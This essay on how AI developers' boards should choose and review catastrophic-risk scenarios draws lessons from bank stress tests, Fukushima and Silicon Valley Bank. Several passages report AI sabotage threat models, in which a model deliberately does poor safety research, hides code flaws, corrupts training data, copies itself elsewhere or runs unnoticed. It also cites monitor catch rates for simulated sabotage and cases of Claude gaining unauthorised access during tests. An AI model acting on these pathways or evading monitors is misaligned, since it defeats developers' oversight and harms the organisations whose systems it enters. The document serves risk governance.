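Combinations of failures need particular attention. In one of Breuer and colleagues' searches, changing each factor separately produced losses that added up to only about 66% of the loss from changing them together. An AI developer that tests its filter, identity checks and monitoring separately could miss a similar effect. It could instead make a rough grid of attackers, routes and failed safeguards, and test cases from different parts of it. Unlike the bank's search, a grid can't guarantee that staff have found the worst plausible case, because it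 covers only what they put in it.

### Putting numbers on AI scenarios

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) explains that researchers often build AI scenarios and estimate risks in separate projects. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has tried to combine the two. Campos and colleagues, who wrote its general framework, want developers to use scenarios to set pairs of thresholds, one for what a model can do and the other for how well the safeguards must work once the model can do it. If staff know the company's risk tolerance and the model's abilities, they can work out how strong the safeguards need to be. Experts would estimate the numbers from test results.

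Murray and colleagues, also at SaferAI, go further and estimate the damage. They multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from each success. In an invented case, 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI lets each group make eight attempts and raises the success rate to 3%, the expected damage rises to $48 million. A test of the attackers' skill alone would miss the part of the increase that comes from extra attempts.

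To estimate the risk without AI, Murray and colleagues rely heavily on past attacks and incident reports, and ask a specialist to check the estimates. In one trial, they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one expert in a field with many past attacks to compare against. A similar trial on engineered pandemics would be much harder to interpret.

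To estimate how much AI adds to a risk, technical staff use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI models. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest one an AI model can reliably do, and to estimate how likely a criminal group with that model would be to complete a particular step of an attack. The experts repeat this for about five levels of difficulty, and a computer combines their answers into a range for the yearly damage. Building one risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the subject.

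Murray and colleagues therefore also tried replacing the experts with a language model, which they gave five invented professional backgrounds. Its estimates changed by at most 3.6 percentage points when they swapped one cybersecurity benchmark for a similar one. The estimates could still be wrong despite being consistent, and Jackson and colleagues also point out that asking AI systems to estimate the danger from AI systems is circular.

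### Why the estimates may be too low

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop where 22 experts discussed these methods for their list of unsolved problems. The most important one for directors is coverage. Staff can model only some of the ways a disaster could happen, so the total estimated risk is often closer to a minimum than to a best guess. If a company tolerates a 1% chance of disaster a year and its modelled scenarios add up to 0.6%, the directors can't conclude that the risk is within that limit.

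Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their ranges show how unsure experts are about the average outcome, but not how much worse than average a single event could be. They expect this to underestimate total damage where a few extreme events cause most of it. The method is therefore least reliable for the events that are a catastrophic-risk committee's main concern. The researchers recommend modelling tail risks separately.

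Most current models also treat their inputs as independent, which Jackson and colleagues think is rarely justified. For example, a language model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it, so it makes both steps of an attack easier. Accounting for these relationships quickly becomes unmanageable, because the number of pairs that might be related grows from ten with five inputs to 45 with ten, and staff would usually have little evidence about any of them.

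Staff cannot check the model's results against past catastrophes the way an insurer can check a flood model against records of floods, because they would have to wait for the disaster they are trying to prevent. They can, however, change each input within a believable range to see which guesses affect the conclusion, although this does not prove that the model is right.

### Using bands and words instead

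Wisakanto and colleagues avoid precise probabilities. Their method is a form of probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers developed for nuclear power and aerospace. In 1975, for example, American nuclear regulators used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a severe reactor accident. Engineers can usually find out how often a pump or valve fails, but people assessing AI mostly have to use their own judgement, guided by standard scales.

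As Murray and colleagues describe the method, assessors multiply the chances that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands and combine these into one of ten risk levels. They finish with a report card that covers the different aspects of the system and records their assumptions. Broad bands suit the weak evidence, but two risks in the same band may differ greatly. Murray and colleagues also warn that such a thorough search can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

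Anthropic mostly describes risks in words. Its February 2026 report divided the sabotage threat model into eight pathways. In two, a model does poor safety research, either generally or on chosen projects. In two more, it helps future models by hiding weaknesses in code or corrupting training data. Another two involve a model escaping the company's control, by copying itself elsewhere or running unnoticed on the company's own computers. The last two involve sabotage inside other AI developers and major governments. Anthropic assessed each pathway, added a short section on other possible pathways, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

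Most of the numbers in the report come from tests of models and safeguards. For example, an AI monitor caught 91% of 187 simulated attempts at subtle sabotage. This is useful evidence about the monitor under those conditions, but it doesn't show how often a model would attempt sabotage or whether real attempts would look like the simulated ones. Anthropic's staff had to use judgement to conclude from such results that the risk was "very low".

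Anthropic also said it would consider this sort of sabotage very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex work and people closely reviewed what they did, but highly plausible if models did important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. These conditions are more helpful to a director than a rating alone, because the director can ask how much of the company's work models now do without close review.

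Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April for Claude Mythos Preview, again set out a threat model and specific pathways before the evidence. In August the company kept the eight pathways but more formally divided the risk into harm through those pathways, harm through unlisted ones, and harm from misalignment that someone had deliberately engineered. It rated the risk from unlisted pathways as low, largely because its staff had thought carefully about what else could happen. The separate rating is an improvement because a director can now ask who looked for other pathways and how, although the people who wrote a list are badly placed to judge how much it leaves out.

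### What staff should give the directors

Directors should see the full list of candidate scenarios before testing starts. The list can be long if it is easy to read. Each scenario needs only one line naming the attacker or cause, the route and the harm, and staff can group near-duplicates under the version they plan to test.

Staff should record a reason for each exclusion that someone else could check. An outside biologist could confirm or dispute "requires equipment that only a few government laboratories own," but would find it hard to argue with "too unlikely." Staff should also separate scenarios they think are implausible from those they have no good way to test. The absence of a test isn't evidence that a scenario is safe, and directors may want to pay someone to develop one.

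The assumptions that could reverse the conclusion belong on the first page. In the example of the accidental change to the filters, staff might spend weeks debating whether a malicious user has a 20% or a 30% chance of finding the gap. Using the higher figure would raise the risk by half, but the risk more than triples if the two checks rely on the same log, so directors should hear about the log first.

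When staff disagree, they should report the original estimates and the reasons for the disagreement, even if they also give an average. Jackson and colleagues note that when two risk models give different answers, the difference can show which assumption matters most. Sometimes the disagreement won't affect the decision. Two teams' estimates of yearly damage might differ by a factor of ten, but both teams might agree that checking contractors' access would reduce the damage more than improving the filter. The board could then support the checks without settling the damage estimate.

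Anthropic has already circulated criticism alongside its own analysis. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues published a trial report on the risk of misaligned behaviour by the company's models, together with one review by Anthropic staff and another by METR. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report, it had five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Directors should get at least as much information as outside reviewers do, including the criticism in the critics' own words rather than a summary by the managers whose work it concerns.

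## What directors' business judgement adds and where it misleads

Even with a full list of scenarios and the critics' objections attached, directors know less biology and computer science than the people who wrote the list. They can still improve it because they know about plans that will change who uses the company's models and can see how failures in different departments might combine. They can also decide how much harm the company should tolerate, and they have some distance from the team whose work is being tested.

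Evidence from banks and a nuclear operator suggests that these contributions can be valuable, but that senior people also use the same business judgement to dismiss scenarios that later come true. Directors should therefore have more freedom to make the tests harder than to make them easier.

### What directors may know that technical staff don't

Staff usually write scenarios about the company as it is now, but directors often know how it is about to change, because they approve major launches, contracts and acquisitions before most employees hear about them. In an invented example, an AI developer's staff test whether its identity checks would stop a poisoner who pays with a stolen card. The board has just approved a confidential deal with a phone company, which will resell the model to 30 million customers and check their identities itself. A director can see that most future users will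 never go through the checks that staff are testing and, without knowing any chemistry, can ask for a second scenario in which the poisoner signs up through the phone company.

Knowing about suppliers can help in the same way. A director who knew only that outside firms provided thousands of people to rate Anthropic's models could have asked what those people could access.

Directors also hear from every department, whereas a safety team may hear mostly from engineers. In another invented example, the sales team promises a large customer uninterrupted service, so engineers let the model keep running if its filter crashes. The finance team saves money by cancelling the contract for weekend monitoring. Each decision is sensible on its own, but if the filter crashes on a Saturday, the model will run unfiltered and unwatched until Monday. A director who heard from both sales and finance might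 notice this risk before anyone else.

Technical expertise can't settle how much harm to tolerate. Suppose staff estimate that releasing a model now carries a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and that four more months of work would halve that chance. Directors have no special moral insight into whether the delay is worthwhile, but they answer for the company, so they should make the decision and defend it.

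Directors have to separate the decision to accept the risk, which is a value judgement that other people can criticise, from the factual question of whether the attack could happen. A director who dislikes the four-month delay has a motive to believe that the attack won't happen.

Directors' distance from the work is useful because people who have spent a year building a safeguard know its weaknesses best but may be reluctant to show them. Suppose a team lists 12 possible attackers, all of whom write in English and use a single account. A director who didn't help build the safeguard can ask the team to add an attacker who splits the same request among five accounts in three languages.

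A director who is distant from the technical team can still have a financial interest in a quick release, for example by owning shares that would rise after it. Anthropic tries to avoid this with the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, who own no shares in the company and are paid only for their time and service. One of them is Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees don't write the catastrophic-risk scenarios, but they can question them when they advise the board and management on critical decisions.

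### How banks missed the 2008 crisis

Banks' stress tests before 2008 show what can happen when specialists choose scenarios with little contact with the rest of the company. The Basel Committee's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) describes banks where risk staff ran the tests largely on their own, and people in the business departments often didn't find the results credible. At many banks, separate units tested different business lines or types of risk, which made it hard to see how losses across the bank might combine.

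At some banks, for example, retail lenders were already cutting back on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records, while traders remained too optimistic about securities backed by the same sort of loans. The committee thought a proper test of the whole bank would have applied the lenders' knowledge to the traders' forecasts. This suggests that people with a view across departments can improve scenarios.

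The committee also found that, among banks highly exposed to the crisis, those that did comparatively well had senior managers who took an active interest in the tests and used the results in strategic decisions. It based this on questionnaires, workshops and supervisors' knowledge, so well-run banks may have been better at many things, including stress testing.

The committee's findings on scenario selection are much less favourable to directors. Before the crisis, banks' "severe" scenarios typically produced losses no larger than three months' earnings. Risk managers at many banks struggled to get senior managers to accept harsher ones, and boards and senior managers often dismissed extreme or innovative scenarios as implausible. With a formal right to approve each scenario, these directors might well have rejected the most useful ones.

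### Why the scenarios were so mild

Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, gave three explanations in his February 2009 speech *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test*. The first is "disaster myopia", people's tendency to underestimate rare events as their memory of the last one fades. British banks had to simulate the sort of downturn expected once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst fall in British economic output was 1.4%, but over a record going back to 1857, the average once-in-25-years fall was 3.8%.

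This is a problem for anyone who relies on experience. A director with a 25-year career has lived through about as much history as the banks' data covered, and may feel sure that a fall of 3.8% is far-fetched. Directors of AI developers have even less relevant experience, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe.

Haldane's second explanation was that each bank's safety depended on other banks in ways it couldn't see. The third was incentives. A few years before the crisis, British officials asked a group of banks which stresses they tested for, and found that the stresses were very modest. Haldane recalls that the other bankers stared at their shoes when one explained that nobody had any incentive to run severe tests and show them to management. If a severe shock came, the banker said, the staff would probably lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would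 have to rescue the bank anyway.

This is a single remark, retold by an official who wanted banks to change. But it fits the Basel Committee's finding that risk managers had trouble getting severe scenarios accepted. Staff at an AI developer could also reason that a large enough disaster would destroy the company no matter what they had tested. Directors who wait for staff to propose severe scenarios may therefore never see any.

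Haldane wanted public authorities to help design scenarios, partly because they ought to be less prone to disaster myopia, though earlier in the same speech he had said that officials were just as likely to suffer from it. More practically for boards, he suggested that banks' risk committees should see the results and that executives should periodically have to explain how they would respond.

### What studies of bank boards found

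In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) looked for a statistical link between how 72 large American bank holding companies oversaw risk and how much risk they took. They gave each company a yearly score for the strength of its risk management, based on six measures. Four concerned the chief risk officer: whether the company had one, whether that person was an executive officer, whether they were among the five best-paid executives, and how their pay compared with the chief executive's. The other two were whether the board's risk committee had an independent member with experience in banking or finance, and whether it met more often than average.

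Tail risk here is the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which was 4.7% across the sample. A typical increase in the score (one standard deviation) went with 5.4% to 13.2% lower tail risk the following year, depending on the method. At the higher figure, the average fall would shrink from 4.7% to about 4.1%. Banks with high scores before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

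This is better evidence for giving the chief risk officer power than for relying on directors' judgement. Banks with more financially experienced independent directors tended to score lower, perhaps because they treated these directors as a substitute for strong internal controls.

*Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that American banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the financial crisis. These banks performed slightly better before the crisis and much worse during it. An earlier version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 financial institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. It defined experts broadly, including people who worked in finance, professional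 investors, and professors of subjects such as accounting. About a quarter of the institutions had no such expert among their independent directors.

One possible explanation is that the experts understood the risks and thought they were good for shareholders, who would keep the profits if the bets succeeded, while government guarantees would cover some of the losses if they failed. Minton and colleagues found that the results were not due to powerful chief executives choosing compliant experts.

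The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. A powerful risk officer may restrain traders, while a knowledgeable director may help the bank pursue its goals, including by taking profitable risks. Recruiting experienced technology investors to its board therefore may not make an AI developer more cautious.

A smaller study, *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015), looked at 200 regional cooperative banks in Germany from 2004 to 2009. Here too, more financial expertise on supervisory boards was associated with more risk, but not with better performance. The researchers suggest that entrepreneurs on the boards were overconfident.

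Evidence from banks bears on whether a board needs a risk committee at all. The Dodd-Frank Act, an American law passed in 2010, required large banks to have one. *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, 2026) found no fall in risk at banks that created a committee because of the law. Banks that had already chosen to have one had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall. Banks whose voluntary committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad loans.

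Stulz and colleagues also interviewed committee chairs, who said they actively monitored management and spoke directly to the chief risk officer, but that regulatory matters took up more than half of their meeting time on average. When asked how often they disagreed with management about risk policy, they gave an average answer of 1.7 on a scale from 1 (never) to 5. This could mean that managers made good proposals or that the committees were too easily satisfied, and the chairs were not neutral judges of their own work.

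### What the correlations can't show

A cautious bank may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid dangerous loans. The two would then go together even if the risk officer made no difference, and forcing a reckless bank to appoint one would achieve little. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to deal with this partly by comparing each bank with itself over time. They concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk couldn't explain the whole result, but acknowledged that the effects of risk appetite and risk officers are very hard to separate. Minton and colleagues likewise couldn't rule out that risk-loving banks would have done even worse without their experts.

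These studies also don't measure the harm that matters most at an AI developer. Ellul and Yerramilli use "tail risk" to mean share-price falls on about a dozen bad days every year. A bank could do well on that measure and still be unprepared for an event that happens once in a century, or one that mainly hurts people who own no shares. The studies give an AI developer some reason to make its head of risk powerful, but none of them examined which scenarios directors added or rejected, so they don't show whether directors can pick good ones.

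### The tsunami estimate at Fukushima

The Fukushima accident shows that a company can hear about a severe scenario and still fail to act on it. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) operated the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on Japan's Pacific coast. In 2002, a government earthquake research body concluded that a large tsunami-causing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast, including near Fukushima.

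In 2008, calculations for TEPCO based on this forecast gave a tsunami height of up to 15.7 metres at the site. The reactor buildings most at risk stood on ground about 10 metres above sea level, and the plant's design assumed a tsunami of less than 6 metres. Staff presented the estimate to Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, and told him that a sea wall might cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. The government's investigation committee described these events in its interim report of December 2011.

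In July 2008 Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the question further, and TEPCO did not start building protection against a 15.7-metre tsunami. He and a colleague regarded the estimate as hypothetical and did not expect such a wave. TEPCO did not tell the nuclear regulator about the estimate until March 7, 2011. Four days later, a tsunami flooded the site and cut off the power needed for cooling, and three reactors melted down.

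Muto had some reason to ask for more research, because experts disagreed about the forecast. A sea wall would have been expensive, but that doesn't prove he dismissed the estimate to save money. The bigger mistake was to do so little while the research continued. TEPCO could have fitted watertight doors or moved some emergency equipment to higher ground without waiting for the experts to agree.

Japanese courts have reached different conclusions about the executives' responsibility. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of criminal negligence, and the Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittals in 2023. The former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, died in 2024, and in March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two, Muto and Ichiro Takekuro.

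Shareholders brought a separate civil case. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay TEPCO about ¥13.3 trillion. It found that the forecast was reliable enough to require action and that making important buildings watertight could have prevented the disaster. The Tokyo High Court reversed the ruling in June 2025 because it found that the executives could not have foreseen the tsunami.

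Hindsight makes the right decision look easier than it was. In 2022, Japan's Supreme Court held that the government was not liable for the Fukushima nuclear disaster, because the tsunami was so much larger than forecast that a sea wall designed for the forecast would probably not have stopped it. But directors have to decide whether a scenario deserves precautions, and the standard for that is lower than the standard for sending someone to prison or making them pay trillions of yen for ignoring it.

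### Silicon Valley Bank's new assumptions

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. It had put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, found that the bank's own model had projected losses beyond its internal limits if rates rose.

In April 2022 the bank changed the model to assume that customers would keep their deposits longer. This made the risk look smaller, although the bank still had the same bonds and customers. The reviewers found the change poorly supported. Many deposits were too recent to provide a useful history, and customers tend to move their money sooner when rates rise.

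A hypothetical bank with simpler numbers shows why this assumption mattered so much. It has $100 billion of bonds that would lose $10 billion if rates rose by two percentage points. It also has $90 billion of deposits that pay almost no interest. These deposits become more valuable to the bank when rates rise, because borrowing elsewhere would cost more. Assuming customers stay for two years, that benefit is worth roughly $3.6 billion, so the estimated overall loss is $6.4 billion. Assuming they stay for four years doubles the benefit to $7.2 billion and cuts the estimated loss by more than half, to $2.8 billion.

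Silicon Valley Bank did something similar with its liquidity stress tests, which estimated whether it would have enough cash if many customers withdrew their money. After failing these tests, it switched to less conservative assumptions. The reviewers also criticised the board for not getting adequate information from managers about the bank's risks and not holding them accountable for managing those risks.

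An AI developer could do the same without deleting a scenario. Suppose a model gives too much help in a test to an imaginary team of five expert scientists, and staff then reduce the team to two. The next result would look better and the scenario's name would stay the same, so directors who saw only the list of scenarios and the latest result would have no reason to object.

### When a bad result costs too much

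Strict safety commitments can create pressure to soften findings. Anthropic's earlier policy required much stronger protections once its models crossed certain capability thresholds, and a pause if it couldn't provide them. As GovAI explains, Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 partly because requirements this demanding gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold.

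According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of Anthropic's new policy, the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development or slowing it drastically. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track, but he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result.

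Karnofsky still thinks demanding goals can work if they are achievable. He credits the old policy with getting many departments to cooperate on better defences against attempts to trick the models into giving dangerous help. For the harder thresholds, his solution was to separate risk assessment from automatic consequences, so a risk report could describe the danger honestly without forcing the company to stop.

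His account is valuable because he admits to a pressure that companies usually avoid discussing. But he was defending a change that gives his employer more freedom to continue, and critics see that change as the loss of an important promise. A company could instead keep strict consequences and give more of the assessment to people who don't stand to lose from them, such as external reviewers.

A board can reduce the pressure on staff and still make its tests matter. When a model or safeguard fails a scenario, executives should have to propose a response by a fixed date, such as improving the safeguard, restricting access or asking the board to accept the risk. Staff can then report a failure without automatically cancelling a release, but nobody can ignore it. Haldane described the alternative at banks, which ran stress tests to satisfy regulators and barely used them to manage risk.

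### A rule for adding and removing scenarios

Directors should be free to add a scenario or make one more severe without proving that it is likely. Removing or softening one should require written technical reasons, because losing a good scenario is a much more serious mistake than testing an unnecessary one.

The rule should apply to executives and technical staff as well as directors, since they too could weaken a test or delay a response at Silicon Valley Bank and TEPCO. It should also cover changes to assumptions. A technical reason has to concern the threat, the system or the test, not a business need such as a release date, and an independent expert should be able to check it.

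| Proposed change | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| A director adds an attacker who signs up through a new reseller | No evidence that such an attack is likely |
| A director raises an attacker's budget from $1 million to $5 million | No evidence that such a budget is likely |
| Staff drop a scenario because another tests the same safeguards in the same way | A written explanation of why the two are duplicates |
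| An executive wants to drop the expert team because testing it would delay a launch | Refusal, unless there is also a technical reason |
| Staff assume a less capable attacker after a model fails a test | Written evidence for the change, with results under both assumptions |
| An executive sends an alarming estimate away for more study | A deadline, and a written decision about temporary protection |

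The list of scenarios could grow until staff can't test them all. They can merge duplicates, but sometimes they will skip a scenario only because they lack time or money. That scenario should stay on the list, marked as untested, so that directors can provide more resources or openly accept the gap.

The rule can't help with scenarios that staff soften before anyone else sees them. Haldane's banker didn't need permission to remove severe scenarios, because nobody had written them down. Directors therefore need to ask for harsh scenarios before testing starts, and to make clear that staff won't suffer for proposing them.

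## Judging the choice when nobody knows the odds

A board that asks for harsh scenarios will probably get some, and it must then decide whether the list is good enough without knowing how likely each scenario is. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" for situations where people don't know the probabilities, can't agree on them, or can't list everything that might happen, and AI developers have all three problems.

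Directors can still check the reasoning behind the list, how much it covers, which assumptions the conclusions depend on, and where the experts disagree. They also have to decide how the company should act on a danger that nobody can confirm or rule out.

### Why past frequencies don't settle it

An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because there are millions of houses and some burn down every year. AI has caused no catastrophe so far, but the record is short. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, about four years ago. Even if the chance of a catastrophe had been 50% a year, there would have been about a 6% chance of going four years without one.

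Showing with 95% confidence that the risk of a catastrophe is below 0.1% a year would take about 3,000 years without one, and the AI models would have to stay the same throughout. Developers replace their models every few months, and a year without a catastrophe with a weak model is little evidence that the next year will be safe with a stronger one.

Near misses are more common than disasters, but the number found depends on where people look. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what its models did during tests. Staff found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering files for METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts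 and found nothing else as serious.

Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither figure is the chance of another incident. All four cases occurred in tests built by the same outside firm, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake, so they are closer to one error than to four independent events. They are good evidence about what to fix but don't help much in predicting future incidents.

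Some well-informed people give numbers anyway. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had just joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He described the figures as a way of stating his beliefs, not as the output of a precise or stable model.

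His fellow directors could check whether the two figures fit together. A steady 4% a year would come to about 11.5% over three years, so he must expect the second and third years to be more dangerous, at about 6% each. That matches his view that AI research could soon accelerate sharply. But checking for consistency can't show whether 4% is closer to the truth than 0.4%.

### What directors can check instead

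People with no technical training can spot some flaws in reasoning. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk from automated research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines the survey. The most important question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "<50% chance", so even if every employee had chosen it, they might have meant 1% or 49%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%.

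Directors could also ask how staff arrived at the final count. Five of the 16 employees first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify, and four settled on the lowest answer. The fifth never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted this as a "no". METR had no reason to think that anyone had pressed the employees hard, but a company that follows up only with those who gave higher answers can expect the result to shift lower.

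Directors can test how much a conclusion depends on an assumption by asking what would follow if the assumption were false. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, assuming that a model that couldn't automate AI research couldn't automate other dangerous research either. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an explicit argument for it. If a model could automate work on toxins first, a survey of AI researchers would be the wrong way to detect it. Anthropic did assess chemical and biological weapons separately, which limits the damage if the assumption is wrong.

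Coverage is harder to check because directors have to look for what has been left out. In its August report, Anthropic made "threat modeling is sufficient" a separate claim within its case on misaligned models. The board could ask someone who didn't write the threat model to spend a day trying to disprove that claim.

Financial supervisors have faced a similar problem with climate change, where past losses are a poor guide to losses in a hotter world. In December 2025 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, published new guidance on climate risk. The regulator expects firms to choose scenarios suited to the decision they are making and to understand the limitations of the models behind them. It also expects firms that lack good data to make suitably cautious assumptions instead of waiting for better figures.

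An insurer might use a moderate flood scenario to set next year's prices and a far more extreme one to find out what would bankrupt it. The extreme scenario is useful even if nobody agrees on how likely it is. An AI developer could likewise use one scenario to set a filter's sensitivity and another to find out whether it could shut a model down over a weekend.

The comparison is limited because climate scientists agree on the basic physics and publish scenarios that any bank can use, while AI researchers disagree about whether some of the main threats exist at all. An AI developer therefore has more reason than a bank does to test against several competing accounts of the danger.

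### How pooling estimates can decide the result

Suppose a developer asks five experts to estimate the yearly chance that attackers use its model to cause a disaster. The developer will keep the scenario on its list if the combined estimate is at least 0.5%. The experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 1% and 5%.

Staff could take the median (the middle answer), the arithmetic mean (the sum of the answers divided by five), or the geometric mean (the fifth root of the answers' product). The table shows the results, and how they would change if one expert gave a more extreme answer.

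| Method | Result | Decision at a 0.5% cut-off | If the highest answer were 10% | If the lowest answer were 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.1% | Drop | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Geometric mean | 0.22% | Drop | 0.25% | 0.09% |
| Arithmetic mean | 1.24% | Keep | 2.24% | 1.24% |

Whether the scenario is kept depends on the method used to combine the experts' estimates, even though the estimates themselves haven't changed. An executive who wanted to drop the scenario could propose using the median, and most directors would take this for a technical detail.

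The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and nobody knows which. It also preserves the average expected harm. If the disaster would kill a million people, the experts' figures imply between 100 and 50,000 deaths a year on average, and the mean of the five is 12,420. The median would give 1,000. But with the mean, one alarmist can decide the outcome, since the 5% answer would put it above the cut-off even if the other four experts had said zero.

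The geometric mean gives equal weight to a tenfold difference in either direction, which suits experts who disagree about whether a risk is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. But one very confident sceptic can lower it a lot, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero. Careless answers at either extreme hardly affect the median, but the same is true of an extreme answer from a lone expert who knows something the others don't.

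Staff should choose how to combine the experts' estimates before collecting them. The arithmetic mean is probably the best default for deciding whether to keep a scenario on the list, because an unnecessary test does much less harm than a missing one. A low average also shouldn't count as a technical reason for removing a scenario, because it doesn't show why the experts think the danger is small.

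The experts' reasons may be more useful than any average of their estimates. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 0.01% and another puts it at 5%, but both think that attackers who stole the model would have a 10% chance of causing one. The first believes the chance of theft is 0.1%, and the second believes it is 50%, so their whole disagreement, a factor of 500, is about theft. The directors could then pay a security firm to try to steal the model, which would help them much more than asking another expert.

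### Weighting experts by past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke devised a method that gives more weight to experts who have judged their own uncertainty well. He described it in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*, and researchers have since used it on subjects such as nuclear safety and volcanic eruptions.

The experts first answer test questions whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the low figure and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. In 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find about one true answer below the low figure, nine between the low and middle figures, nine between the middle and high, and one above the high.

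Suppose one expert's results are 1, 10, 8 and 1, and another's are 5, 5, 5 and 5. Cooke's calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least as badly as the expert did by chance. The first expert scores about 0.97, and the second scores about 0.0001 because half the true answers fell outside the second expert's ranges, which should have contained 90% of them.

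The organiser multiplies the calibration score by a second score for precision, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The organiser gives no weight to experts with very poor calibration and takes a weighted average of the others' estimates.

The weights could easily change the decision about the disaster scenario. If only two experts passed, one who said 0.1% with 80% of the weight and one who said 5% with 20%, the combined estimate would be 1.08%. If the expert who said 1% had passed instead of the one who said 5%, with the same 20% of the weight, the estimate would be 0.28% and the company would drop the scenario.

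For AI catastrophes, the main difficulty is finding suitable test questions. An organiser could ask how well the next model will score on a biology test, or how long volunteers will take to complete a laboratory task. But someone good at predicting test scores may be no better than anyone else at predicting an attack.

Waiting won't identify the better experts quickly either. If the true risk is 1% a year, there is a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and if it is 0.01%, the chance is 99.9%. Ten such years would therefore be only slight evidence for the lower figure. Cooke's method is more useful for parts of a scenario that staff can soon check, such as how quickly models will improve. It can also show directors that an expert whose presentation persuaded them is badly overconfident.

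### Treating a danger as real until someone rules it out

A company can take precautions before it knows whether a danger exists, as OpenAI did in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

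The finding was preliminary. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* notes that OpenAI had not formally classified Astra as Critical. The company still paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test the model.

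These precautions took considerable computing power and time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and put its largest planned run on hold, partly because of the Hugging Face breach in July. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety concerns.

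A board can often decide whether a precaution is worth its cost without knowing the probability of the danger. Suppose a year of extra security costs $50 million and would prevent a disaster whose harm the board values at $100 billion, counting deaths as well as damage. The precaution is worthwhile if the yearly chance of the disaster is above 0.05%. Four of the five experts in the earlier example gave higher figures, so the board could go ahead without deciding who was right. If the security would prevent only half the harm, the break-even point would rise to 0.1%, exactly the figure two of the experts gave, and the decision would be much closer.

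The company also needs to specify in advance what would count as ruling the danger out. If it demands certainty, the precautions will last forever. If it accepts weak evidence, such as a survey whose lowest possible answer is "<50% chance", they may end too early. It could require a result that outside reviewers agree would have looked different if the danger were real.

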